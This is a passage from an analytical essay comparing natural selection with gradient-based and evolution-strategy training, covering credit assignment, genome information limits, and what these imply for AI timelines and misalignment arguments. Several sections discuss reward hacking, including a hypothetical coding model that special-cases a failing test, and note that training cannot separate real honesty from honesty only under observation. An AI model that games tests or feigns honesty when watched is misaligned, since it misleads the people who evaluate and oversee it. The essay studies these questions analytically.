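The gradient step goes straight uphill. A mutation at an angle to it achieves a share of the gradient step's improvement equal to the cosine of that angle. When the number of dimensions, d, is a billion, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, and the cosine varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 1 in 31,600. Half the mutants are therefore slightly worse than their parent. The best of n draws from a bell curve is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, or 3.7 for a thousand mutants. So the best mutant achieves about √(2 ln n / d), or 0.012 per cent, of the gradient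 step's improvement. (The formula is slightly high for a thousand mutants, and a more exact figure is 0.010 per cent.) For a million mutants, the formula gives only about 0.017 per cent.

Keeping only the best mutant discards the other 999 results. We could instead average all the mutations, weighting each by how far its score lies above or below the mean. A below-average mutation gets a negative weight, so the average moves away from it. The uphill parts of the mutations add up, while the sideways parts mostly cancel. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that if the uphill part of the average has length 1, the sideways part has length √((d − 1)/n), which is about 1,000 here. The average's cosine with the gradient is therefore about √(n/(n + d)), or 0.001.

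That is 0.1 per cent of the gradient step's improvement, but eight to ten times what the best mutant achieved. Matching that 0.1 per cent by picking a single winner would take about 10²¹⁷ mutants. Averaging would need about 333 million mutants to reach a cosine of 0.5.

Selection in real populations has elements of both. It is closer to picking a winner when one lineage of bacteria displaces all the others, and closer to the weighted average when thousands of variants in a large sexual population become more or less common at the same time.

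The numbers change greatly if only a few directions matter. *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (2026) reports that, on common language tasks, the number of directions a search needs (the intrinsic dimension) can be far smaller than the number of parameters. If the score depends on only 1,000 of the billion directions, movement in the others doesn't affect it, so we can replace d with 1,000.

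| Method | Share of the gradient step's improvement if all 1 billion directions matter | Share if only 1,000 matter |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 mutants | 0.012% | 12% |
| Weighted average of 1,000 mutants | 0.1% | 71% |
| Weighted average of 30 mutants | 0.017% | 17% |

The right-hand column compares movement only within the directions that affect the score. The whole step is still almost at right angles to the gradient, because nearly all of it goes in directions that don't. A direction that doesn't affect an arithmetic score may still affect how well the model answers chemistry questions.

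### When selection follows a gradient

In 1979 Russell Lande published a biological version of gradient ascent. His equation, Δz̄ = Gβ, gives the change in a population's average traits over one generation. β is the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to each average trait, and G measures how much heritable variation each trait has and how much the traits vary together.

Suppose height and weight each have a heritable variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and the slope of selection is 0.2 for height and 0 for weight. Average height rises by 0.2, and average weight rises by 0.1 because tall parents tend to pass on greater weight too. A trait with no heritable variation can't respond, however steep the slope. The equation assumes that heritable values follow a bell curve. β is the slope of mean fitness only if, in addition, an individual's fitness doesn't depend on how common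 its type is, which rules out cases like the toxin-making bacteria. G itself changes over the generations, so the equation alone can't predict a million years of evolution.

*The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* (Frank, 2025) fits natural selection and many learning algorithms into one formula of this general form. The formula covers so many processes that it can't show how similar any two of them are.

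Simplifying selection a good deal brings us closer to a proof of equivalence. Suppose the genome is a list of continuous numbers, a fixed function assigns each genome a fitness, and mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. A single asexual parent produces two offspring at a time, and the fitter one is more likely to replace it. Each mutation is then as likely as its opposite, but the one that increases fitness is more likely to survive. Movements at right angles to the gradient cancel on average, so the average step follows the gradient. The result also holds with many mutations and sex, provided that genes mix throughout the population, but not if the population splits into species.

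Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove a precise version for neural networks. Their procedure mutates every weight of a single network by a random amount with standard deviation σ. It always keeps the mutant if the error doesn't rise. If the error rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutant with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β (unrelated to Lande's) makes it less likely to accept a given rise. As σ approaches zero, the weights move as they would under gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. If the procedure never accepts a rise in error, the weights still follow the gradient on average, but their average speed no longer depends on the gradient's steepness.

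They checked this on small networks. In a network with 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 separate runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. Single runs varied around that average, and when the test was more lenient, a single run barely resembled gradient descent. The match fails when mutations are large, though large mutations can still lead to a different kind of learning.

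Two processes can have the same average direction but take very different amounts of time. Under the strict rule, each mutation moves the network uphill by about 0.4σ on average, while the noise has a length of about σ√(d/2). Steady movement adds up faster than noise, but if the gradient kept pointing the same way, it would take about πd mutations for the progress to equal the accumulated noise. That is about 23,500 mutations for the network with 7,489 parameters and more than 3 billion for a model with a billion.

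The noise also differs. In ordinary training it comes from the choice of examples, so weights that respond to the same examples tend to drift together, whereas in these models of selection the random part of each mutation changes each weight independently.

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant calls an ability evolvable if selection on overall performance can get close to it without the population or the number of generations growing explosively as the problem gets larger. Vitaly Feldman proved that, in Valiant's basic setting, the evolvable abilities are exactly those an algorithm can learn using only measurements of how well various guesses correlate with the right answers.

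A lamp is wired to a panel of 100 switches and lights when an odd number of switches in some hidden group are on. A guess that gets the group wrong by one switch predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss, so selection can't favor guesses that are nearly right. Someone who could see the individual trials could work out the group from little more than a hundred of them by solving simultaneous equations. Gradient descent usually fails on large problems of this kind too, because the slope contains almost no information about which group is right. Its advantage over selection is large only where there is a useful slope to follow.

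### Evolution strategies on language models

Evolution strategies are training methods that use the weighted average described above instead of backpropagation. For years they seemed impractical for large models, and developers used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million parameters. But in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of up to 8 billion parameters with a population of 30.

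The main test was Countdown, in which a model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers with basic arithmetic. The test compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods of gradient-based reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model attempt each problem several times, then uses a gradient step to make the attempts that beat the group's average more probable. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. Evolution strategies raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while neither gradient method got it above 0.5 per cent.

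Other researchers found a smaller gap. In tests on models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports evolution strategies scoring within three or four points of GRPO, without the large lead on Countdown. It suggests that differences in implementing and tuning GRPO may explain the disagreement. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a 4-billion-parameter model and again a population of 30. After 100 rounds, evolution strategies were ahead of GRPO on three of four tasks but behind on chemistry, at 68.1 per cent against 74.9. After 300 rounds they were ahead on all four, by between 1.5 and 5.2 points.

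So evolution strategies roughly match gradient-based training, even though they should capture only a few thousandths of one per cent of a gradient step's improvement. The obvious explanation is that few directions matter in fine-tuning, and Hoy and colleagues' measurements fit it well. After the first task, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had, in a direction nearly at right angles to GRPO's. By their theory, noise alone should move the weights a distance of α√(dT/N), where α is the step size, d the number of parameters, T the number of rounds and N the population. With their settings (α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30), this comes to about 87, and they measured 87.28. For all four tasks in a row, the formula gives 173 and they measured 173.00, so almost all of the change was random drift that happened not to lower the score.

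Over the four tasks, evolution strategies lowered the model's accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO raised it slightly. On a test of following instructions, the model gained 2.2 points under evolution strategies and lost 1.3 under GRPO. The drop in general knowledge is roughly what one would expect if training pushed the weights at random in every direction that the current task didn't test.

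Dailey and colleagues found that in long stretches of training, all 30 mutants did worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. Mutations in a space this large have nearly the same length, so moving too far lowers every mutant's score by about the same amount. The small differences between their scores still show which way is uphill. With the settings in their language-model runs, the combined update is about eleven times shorter than a single mutation. If the harm from moving too far grows with the square of the distance, the combined update does about 120 times less of that harm than a single mutation, but it still moves uphill about half as far as a typical mutant moves up or down the slope. When they used only the best mutant's mutation, scaled down to the length of the combined update, the model still improved, but less.

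Nothing like this happens in nature. If every mutant animal did worse than its unmutated siblings, the siblings' descendants would take over. Sex can combine good mutations from two survivors, but offspring don't inherit the opposite of a relative's harmful mutation. Evolution strategies use random mutations, as biology does, but then do arithmetic on them that biology can't do, so their success is weaker evidence about natural selection than their name suggests.

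It also depends on earlier training by gradient descent. All the language models in these experiments had been pretrained, and fine-tuning mostly had to adjust abilities they already had. Dailey and colleagues did train one network from random weights, but it had 60,000 parameters and classified images of handwritten digits. Work on larger models concentrates on reducing the computation each mutation needs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) builds each mutation from small matrices. Kaya and Hashemi improved that method in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), testing it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they compared their version with the earlier one and not with gradient-based training.

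Qiu and colleagues also looked at reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They rewarded a model only for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct answer. With little or no penalty for drifting away from the original model's behaviour, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies never did this, even without such a penalty, and reached comparable scores. The proposed explanation is that evolution strategies favour models that still score well when their weights are slightly altered, so a hack that depends on precise weights would not survive mutation. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task, one model and four runs at each setting. Mutation also would not prevent a hack that is easy to find from many nearby starting points.

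### One score for a long attempt

Backpropagation solves only part of the credit problem in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) while working on a maths problem, and a checker then marks the final answer right or wrong. Backpropagation can calculate how each weight affected the probability of each token, but not which tokens made the answer right, because the checker gave one mark for all of them. This difficulty doesn't arise in pretraining, where every token has its own right answer.

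Say the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average score is 0.25, so a simple method gives each token in the successful attempts a weight of +0.75 and each token in the failures −0.25. If one successful attempt contains a blunder that the model later corrected, the training step makes the blunder more probable, along with the rest of that attempt. Over many attempts, blunders will appear more often in failures than in successes, and their average credit will become negative. Natural selection similarly requires many individuals with different mixtures of mutations to separate the good ones from the bad.

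A single pass-or-fail mark carries at most 1 bit of information, and it carries that much only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits, which is 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10 per cent and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent. The average falls because most attempts at a hard problem are expected to fail, so another failure adds little information. At a 1 per cent pass rate, all eight attempts in a group fail 92 per cent of the time. Every score then equals the group's average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

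In pretraining, if the model gives each correct next token a probability of one quarter, each token carries 2 bits, so 10,000 tokens of ordinary text carry 20,000 bits. This overstates pretraining's advantage over outcome-based reinforcement learning, because many of those bits concern spelling, names and other details that have little to do with hard problems, while the fraction of a bit from a maths problem concerns whether the model can solve it. Even so, the difference is so large that outcome-based reinforcement learning resembles evolution more closely than pretraining does. In evolution, if the number of surviving children varies at random around two, it carries about 2.5 bits for a whole lifetime, most of them due to luck.

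The resemblance is limited because a developer can run thousands of attempts in the time one animal takes to grow up, and gradient descent still computes how every weight contributed to every token. Developers can also get more information from each attempt by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time or by scoring the separate steps. Scoring steps is harder than it sounds, though, and Qiu and colleagues cite several studies in which assigning credit to individual tokens was difficult and some in which it may not have helped.

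When one score covers a long attempt, gradient-based training also has to rely on a noisy estimate of the gradient, which probably explains part of how evolution strategies keep up with gradient methods in fine-tuning. Evolution strategies make one random change to the weights and then let the model answer without further randomness, whereas GRPO makes a random choice at every token, so the noise builds up with length.

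### Whether finer credit makes a system better aligned

Backpropagation computes how a small change to each weight would affect a score. If two strategies earn the same score, even a perfect calculation gives no reason to prefer the one we wanted. This weakens the argument that evolution failed because it was imprecise, and that gradient descent should give us the system we asked for because it can adjust every weight according to its exact effect.

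A hypothetical coding model has to make a failing test pass. In 2 per cent of its attempts it fixes the bug, in 10 per cent it writes code that detects the test and returns the expected answer, and in the rest it fails. Both successful strategies score 1, and failure scores 0. In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, each strategy has one adjustable number that controls how often the model uses it. The slope of the average score with respect to that number is the strategy's probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average. The average score here is 0.12, so the slope is 0.02 × 0.88 = 0.0176 for fixing the bug and 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.088 for cheating.

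This calculation has no noise and assigns all credit correctly. After one large gradient step (a step size of 10), the model fixes the bug in about 4 per cent of attempts and cheats in about 42 per cent, so the cheat has gone from five times as common as the fix to ten times. Natural selection between two equally fit variants would have left the ratio at five to one, apart from chance. In a real network the strategies share weights and the numbers would differ, but better credit assignment still wouldn't distinguish the fix from the cheat.

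A developer who notices the cheating can change the score. If the cheat now scores −1, the average in this example becomes −0.08, so the slope for cheating becomes 0.10 × (−0.92) = −0.092, and training immediately begins to suppress it. An animal breeder in the same position would have to wait for suitable mutations and then for several generations. The developer's advantage depends on noticing the cheat. If it fools the people or programs that assign the score, finer credit strengthens it faster.

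Gradient descent also produces weight updates that researchers can inspect. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that these updates changed direction much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. When they confined the updates to directions typical of clean training, the model took longer to start exploiting shortcuts in mathematical problems. The technique did not eliminate the problem, and it requires a reference from training that someone already trusts to be clean.

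Humans may lack a direct desire for genetic fitness partly because natural selection assigns credit so bluntly. Suppose a gene had made people care slightly more about their descendants, and as a result they had 0.1 per cent more of them. Chance would almost certainly have eliminated the gene soon after it appeared. Gradient descent wouldn't need to wait for a mutation, and with enough examples it could follow a slope that small. To the extent that humans lack this desire because selection was too noisy to favour it, we should expect AI training to do better.

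Assigning credit more precisely doesn't weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's own explanation, because a taste for sweetness and a desire for calories had the same results, so a more precise process would have had no difference to detect. Their premise that gradient descent works only through outward results needs a small correction, since backpropagation uses the network's internal weights and activations to calculate gradients. The loss still usually depends only on the network's output.

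### Verdicts

This difference strengthens the argument about timelines. Backpropagation is good evidence that engineers can search at least as well as evolution did, and it is the kind of outside evidence that Shulman and Bostrom asked for. It is much less clear how much faster backpropagation makes progress. We can't divide the age of life on Earth by the ratio between a mutation and a gradient step, because that ratio depends on how many directions matter and whether there is a slope to follow. The advantage is also greatest in pretraining and smallest when weeks of work are scored by a single result, as they are in many of the most valuable human tasks. And if Byrnes and Pope's comparison is the right one, we can learn little from the efficiency of gradient descent about how long researchers will take to find a better learning algorithm.

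This difference in credit assignment slightly weakens the argument for misalignment. It removes noisy selection as a reason to expect AI systems to end up with the wrong goals, and it lets developers correct faults that they can recognise and score. But the argument is just as strong when a good strategy and a bad one get the same score, and a more efficient search may find the bad one sooner.

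## How much information a genome can carry

Natural selection stores what it learns in genomes, and gradient descent stores what it learns in a model's weights. On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most important difference they know of between the two processes is how much each can learn. That difference could come from a limit on how much a genome can hold or on how much selection can add to it in a generation, and one of these limits is tighter than the other.

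### What fits in a genome, a model and a brain

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four chemical letters and takes 2 bits to specify, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 2.1 terabytes, 2,800 times as much. Neither figure measures how much natural selection or gradient descent learned, because random noise can take up as much space as an encyclopaedia.

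One way to estimate the genome's useful content is to count the sites where a mutation usually does harm, though Peck and Waxman (2025) argue in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* that nobody should rely on this method. They estimate that such sites make up at least 7 per cent of the human genome. At 2 bits per site, that gives at least 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books.

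Their reason is that genes interact. In the version of a standard model with the most interactions, the effect of changing any base depends on every other base, and evolution stops when no single change would help. A genome of 5 million bases reaches that point after only about 17 beneficial mutations. Any single change would then be harmful, so the counting method gives 10 million bits, even though nearly all of the sequence is still the random one it started with. Real genomes have fewer interactions than this, but interactions are still common.

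*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) explains other reasons the count can be wrong. Several different sequences can often do the same job, and then a site under selection holds less than 2 bits. Selection can also spread information thinly across many sites. In one simulation, selection shifted each of 1,000 sites so slightly that a site held only 0.088 bits, but together the sites held 88. So 750 megabytes is an upper limit, and 49 megabytes is a rough guess that could be too high or too low.

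Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured models' capacity more directly in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model's predictions let you encode a string in 100 bits, the model must be holding the other 604. As the dataset grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

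At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model with 1.05 trillion parameters could hold about 470 gigabytes, about 630 times the genome's ceiling. This is a long extrapolation, since the models in these tests had at most about 20 million parameters. The number of bits per parameter also depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) sums up earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 for one group of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers add in fine-tuning. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 when models memorised random labels. Even at 0.8 bits, the large model could hold about 100 gigabytes.

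A model's capacity to store random strings doesn't measure how much it knows. A model that can add has learned a rule that covers endless sums and may take very few bits. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorise particular passages until they are full, then begin to replace them with patterns that many passages share. One model they mention has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about one bit per 520 tokens, so large models have a bottleneck too.

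The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, a mismatch the neuroscientist Anthony Zador named the "genomic bottleneck". In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) assumes 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, over 600,000 times what the genome could hold. The genome can therefore only contain rules for wiring, such as which types of cell connect to which. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so its genome could list every connection many times over.

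### How much selection can add in a generation

Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities. In the 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky considers a population in which every couple has 16 children, of whom 2 survive to breed. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so selection supplies at most 3 bits per generation. Even if only carriers of a particular genotype survived, its share of the population could rise at most eightfold per generation. A genotype that starts in one of 4,096 individuals therefore needs at least four generations to spread to the whole population, which gains 12 bits.

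When each couple has n children, selection can add at most log₂(n/2) bits of information per generation. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends this formula, which Worden first derived in 1995. The geneticist Motoo Kimura had already put the maximum at one bit per generation in 1961, defining a generation as the time in which a population doubles. Selection usually works far more slowly than these limits allow. Worden gives the example of a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and evolves in ten stages, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. At each stage, one animal in 16 has the right combination by chance, and its type needs about 130 generations to reach half the population. The whole organ therefore takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

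This reasoning assumes that survivors pass on their genotypes whole, but sex breaks genotypes up. The physicist David MacKay built a model in which a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. If half the sites are good at the start, the number varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. With 100 million sites, that is 4,000 more good sites in one generation. Mating then reshuffles the survivors' genes, and the next halving can do the same again. Without sex, MacKay found a gain of about one bit per generation.

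This result is surprising, and it depends partly on what one counts as information. The 4,000 extra good sites raise the frequency of the good version of each site from 50 per cent of the population to 50.004 per cent. Someone who read one genome from the new generation would learn only about half a bit in total about which versions are good. But the shifts build up, and after about 20,000 generations nearly all 100 million sites are good, which averages about 5,000 bits per generation.

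Worden calls it absurd to assume that the benefits of good sites simply add up. A protein's shape doesn't depend on its parts in that way, and a chain of chemical reactions needs every one of its enzymes. The enzyme example is weaker than he thinks, because effects that multiply become additive when we take logarithms. The real problem is variants that help alongside some genes and do harm alongside others, because reshuffling genes breaks up the combinations that worked.

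Hledík and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require fitness to be additive. They define information as the difference between where a population is likely to end up with selection and where it would end up through mutation and chance alone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The parents of the next generation are kN draws from the present one. N is the population size, and k is 1 without sex and 2 with it.
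2. Without selection, the odds of drawing a genotype equal its share of the population. Selection tilts those odds, and C measures the tilt in bits. If half the population can't breed and the rest do equally well, C is 1.
3. The draws are independent, so the tilts add up to kNC bits.
4. The information in the population can't increase by more than this total tilt, so it grows by at most kNC bits in a generation.

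This limit is about N times looser than the old one. The old limit holds for very strong selection, which puts most of the tilt into making a variant spread quickly. Guaranteeing that a single copy among 10,000 takes over in one generation requires a C of log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits, and the population gains the same 13 bits. Weak selection only slightly changes the odds that a variant eventually takes over, and the population can gain up to N bits for each bit of C.

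For a human-like population with N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation, enough to fill a tenth of the genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that this much accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed. Sex also helps a population keep the information it has gained. Without sex, selection can protect only about ln(N)/μ bits from new mutations, where μ is the mutation rate per site. With N = 10,000 and a human mutation rate, that would be about 100 megabytes.

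### What a batch of text can add

In the experiments on random strings, each training step used 2,048 strings of 704 bits, or 1.4 million bits in total. After a million steps, a model with 6.9 million parameters held only about 25 million bits, an average of 25 bits per step. The model may have reached its capacity long before the end, in which case this average understates how fast it could learn. Even so, the gap suggests that it is misleading to compare the bits a batch supplies with the bits selection retains.

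For a fairer comparison, suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, which takes 3.75 million steps. If each token carries 2 bits, each batch supplies 8 million bits. If the model can store 3.6 bits per parameter, dividing its total capacity by the number of steps gives the average number of bits it can keep from each batch.

| Process | Bits per generation or training step |
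|---|---|
| Worden's sense organ | 0.03 |
| Selection with 16 children per couple, by the older bound | at most 3 |
| Human-like population, by Hledík and colleagues' bound | at most 600 |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | room for about 7,700 |
| Model with 1.05 trillion parameters | room for about 1 million |

Yudkowsky and Soares write that selection on our ancestors could add only "a handful" of bits per generation. The newer bound doesn't rule out hundreds, but they still seem right that a large model in pretraining can learn more from a thousand batches than a thousand generations can add to a genome. A training step also usually takes seconds, while a human generation takes over twenty years. The information gap is much smaller in outcome-based reinforcement learning, where each attempt provides at most one bit.

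### Networks built from a small genome

Zador thinks the bottleneck may be useful. A genome that can't describe a whole brain has to encode rules that work in many places, and such rules may also work better in new situations. He notes that one species of lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so chemistry didn't force the human genome to be so small.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They used one small network as a genome for a larger one. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair builds the whole large network. Training went in rounds:

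1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the weights that resulted.
3. Rebuild the large network from the small one, and start again.

For recognising handwritten digits they ran 500 rounds. They then tested a large network that came straight from its genome, with no further training.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy after ordinary training |
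|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs (ten classes) | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on either task. On the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well before any training of its own as a fully trained one. So a short set of rules can specify a lot of skill, at least on tasks of this size.

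The evidence that such rules carry over to new tasks is mixed. A genome from the digits made learning to recognise clothes slightly slower than starting from nothing, but one from the photographs helped with reading house numbers. When the researchers transferred only the lowest two layers, training was faster with the compressed version than with the original weights. On the original task, the compressed networks started at a higher score but then followed the same curve as the others, so compression didn't speed up learning. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that networks with feedback connections could solve two test tasks equally well with far more compressible weights.

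These experiments are good evidence about what a small genome can hold, but they don't show that natural selection could find such a genome, and they provide almost no evidence about how long that would take. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both networks, and in each round they copied what the large network had learned back into its genome, which animals can't do.

### Whether a genome could specify the goal

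Critics of the misalignment argument use the bottleneck to explain why humans don't want genetic fitness. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome of reasonable size could reliably produce an adult who wants something so abstract, whatever environment the adult grew up in. But some possible brain would want it, and training directly sets an AI's weights, which are its equivalent of a brain. If selection failed because no available genome could produce that desire, its failure is very weak evidence about a process that can adjust every weight.

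A small part of the genome could store the sentence "Have as many descendants as possible" many times over, since it takes only a few hundred bits to write down. The difficulty is connecting the sentence to a brain's desires. People learn the concept of a descendant, and the neurons that come to represent it can differ from person to person, so a gene has no fixed place to attach a desire to it. Things with a constant look or smell are easier. Rats fear the smell of foxes without having met one, and monkeys that grew up without seeing any faces still prefer to look at them. Genetic fitness has no constant look or smell, and until recently nobody had the concept.

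This is a good explanation, but "impossible" is too strong. Genes can make people want things much closer to fitness than sweetness. Babies have a recognisable look, and many people badly want children and grandchildren. Selection could presumably have made that desire stronger, though this might have interfered with other things our ancestors needed. The limits of the genome therefore explain only part of the gap between what people want and what selection favoured.

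It also doesn't follow that developers can do what evolution couldn't. They can change any of a trillion weights, but they don't know which ones to change to make a model honest, and gradient descent can't distinguish real honesty from honesty only under observation if both score equally well. The critics have shown that AI training lacks one obstacle that evolution faced, which makes the human case weaker evidence, but they haven't shown that training will produce the right goal rather than another it could also produce.

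### Whether the bottleneck made people friendly

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a nearly opposite lesson. Our ancestors did better if others thought they were good friends. A genome could not hold a complete guide to faking friendship, but genes that made people real friends were "a simple hack" with much the same result. People also had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. Gradient descent needs the simple solution much less, because it can store an enormous number of conversational patterns. On this view, an AI in the same social world as our ancestors might learn to act like a friend in every situation that training covered, without caring about anyone.

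This is compatible with what the critics say, because they define success as instilling the goal a process selects for, which a wider bottleneck probably helps with, while Yudkowsky and Soares define it as producing the sort of values people like. Selection never favoured kindness for its own sake, so if humans are kind partly because the genome has little space, a process with more space could produce minds that fit its selection criterion more closely but are less kind.

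Shuvaev and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to run forwards as fast as it could. Without compression, it often found odd ways to score well, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. Networks built from a compressed genome ran normally, and they adapted faster than the uncompressed ones when the researchers increased gravity by half. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) claims more generally that such compression filters out "alien errors", which are bizarre mistakes specific to one overfitted solution.

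But the cheetah's genome was only about five times smaller than its network, and the main comparison rests on four training runs. Running normally is also very different from being a friend. Simplicity favours short descriptions, but "be kind to whoever can repay you" is about as short as "be kind". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most evolved animals aren't like humans in this respect, and that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. Lions have a genomic bottleneck too, so the bottleneck can't be enough to produce friendship, though it might still be one of several things needed.

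Another problem with the bottleneck argument is that the genome limits what people are born with much more than what they learn. Adults have ample room in their brains to learn elaborate ways of lying, and some do. If most people keep caring about their friends anyway, the explanation must involve lasting drives or how childhood rewards shape what people value. A learner with a large memory could have either. The argument is therefore strongest if the genome fixes adult motives fairly directly, and weaker if, as Byrnes thinks, the genome mostly supplies rewards and a way of learning.

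How much simplicity matters in AI training probably depends on the stage. In pretraining, there is far more text than a model can memorise, so it has to find general patterns. In reinforcement learning, a million attempts marked pass or fail supply at most a million bits, while a model with 1.05 trillion parameters could store almost 4 trillion. The model would have enough capacity to learn a separate trick for every kind of test, although gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the bottleneck, developers should worry most about its absence at this stage.

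### Whether a short recipe is easy to find

Supporters of short timelines can also appeal to the bottleneck. The genome has to hold whatever lets a newborn grow into a thinking adult, along with much else. If 750 megabytes is enough for all of that, the recipe for a general learner must be short, and people may soon be able to write one. Some forecasts use the genome's size to guess how many parameters an AI will need.

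Worden allows animals 100 million generations since brains first became complex, with a tenth of a bit of new brain design in each. That gives only 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, about the length of two books. Because our ancestors' brains grew rapidly for only the last 2 million years or so, he concludes that the design peculiar to humans is at most a few per cent of the total, which is less than teams of programmers routinely write.

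These numbers depend heavily on the disputed speed limit. At 25 years per generation, 2 million years is 80,000 generations. A tenth of a bit per generation then gives 1 kilobyte of new design, while the 600 bits allowed by Hledík and colleagues' bound would give 6 megabytes, more than Worden's estimate for the entire brain. So we can't conclude from the speed of evolution that the human addition was tiny. Zador has a different reason for thinking it was small, which is that he knows of no basic principle in the human brain that is missing from a mouse's. In 2019 he expected that matching a mouse would be most of the work of matching a human. Language models have since learned to write programs without first learning to forage or build a nest, but that doesn't affect his claim about brains.

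Zador would also reject the phrase "general learner". He thinks animals' abilities depend largely on innate structure, and that selection restricts learning to what a species needs. Closely related species of deer mice, for example, dig different kinds of burrow, and each digs its own kind even when raised by mothers of the other species. If human intelligence depends on thousands of small inherited adjustments like this, the genome's recipe for it might take up few megabytes but contain no compact principle for an engineer to discover.

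How long a genome or a training program must be also depends on what its surroundings already provide. A genome does nothing without a cell that contains the machinery to read it, and a child does not learn to talk without people to talk to. A few hundred lines of code can train a simple language model, but only with software libraries and chips that took decades to develop, and with text from the internet.

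Most importantly, short things can be very hard to find. A 256-bit encryption key fits on one line, but nobody will ever guess it by trying possibilities. Similarly, an instruction to find the network that plays Go best, an example Zador uses for another purpose, is a very short recipe for a strong player, but whoever follows it still has to do all the work of finding the network. A search is easy when there is a path on which each step brings a visible improvement. The ancestors of humans must have had such a path, because every stage had to survive. That path could have been very unusual, and we can't tell from the size of the genome, because the limits on selection would make the recipe for any evolved species fairly short.

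### Verdicts

The bottleneck moderately supports the timelines argument. It rules out the possibility that a mind like ours needs a design too long for people to write, and a design that fit in a 750-megabyte genome won't be too large for gradient descent. It doesn't show how long finding that design will take. The support is strongest if engineers already have roughly the right learning algorithm and mainly need to run it on a larger scale. We have to judge whether they do from AI research rather than from genomes.

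The bottleneck makes human evolution less informative about AI misalignment. People don't want genetic fitness, probably in part because genes can't easily attach a desire to a learned concept, and training doesn't have that problem. This moderately weakens the argument from human evolution to AI misalignment, but doesn't affect the worry about different goals that score equally well in training. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about friendship supports concern about misalignment, though less strongly, because it rests on an unproven account of how kindness evolved. It counts against assuming that AI systems will acquire human decency the way our ancestors did.

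## Learning lost at death and the claim of a sudden jump in ability

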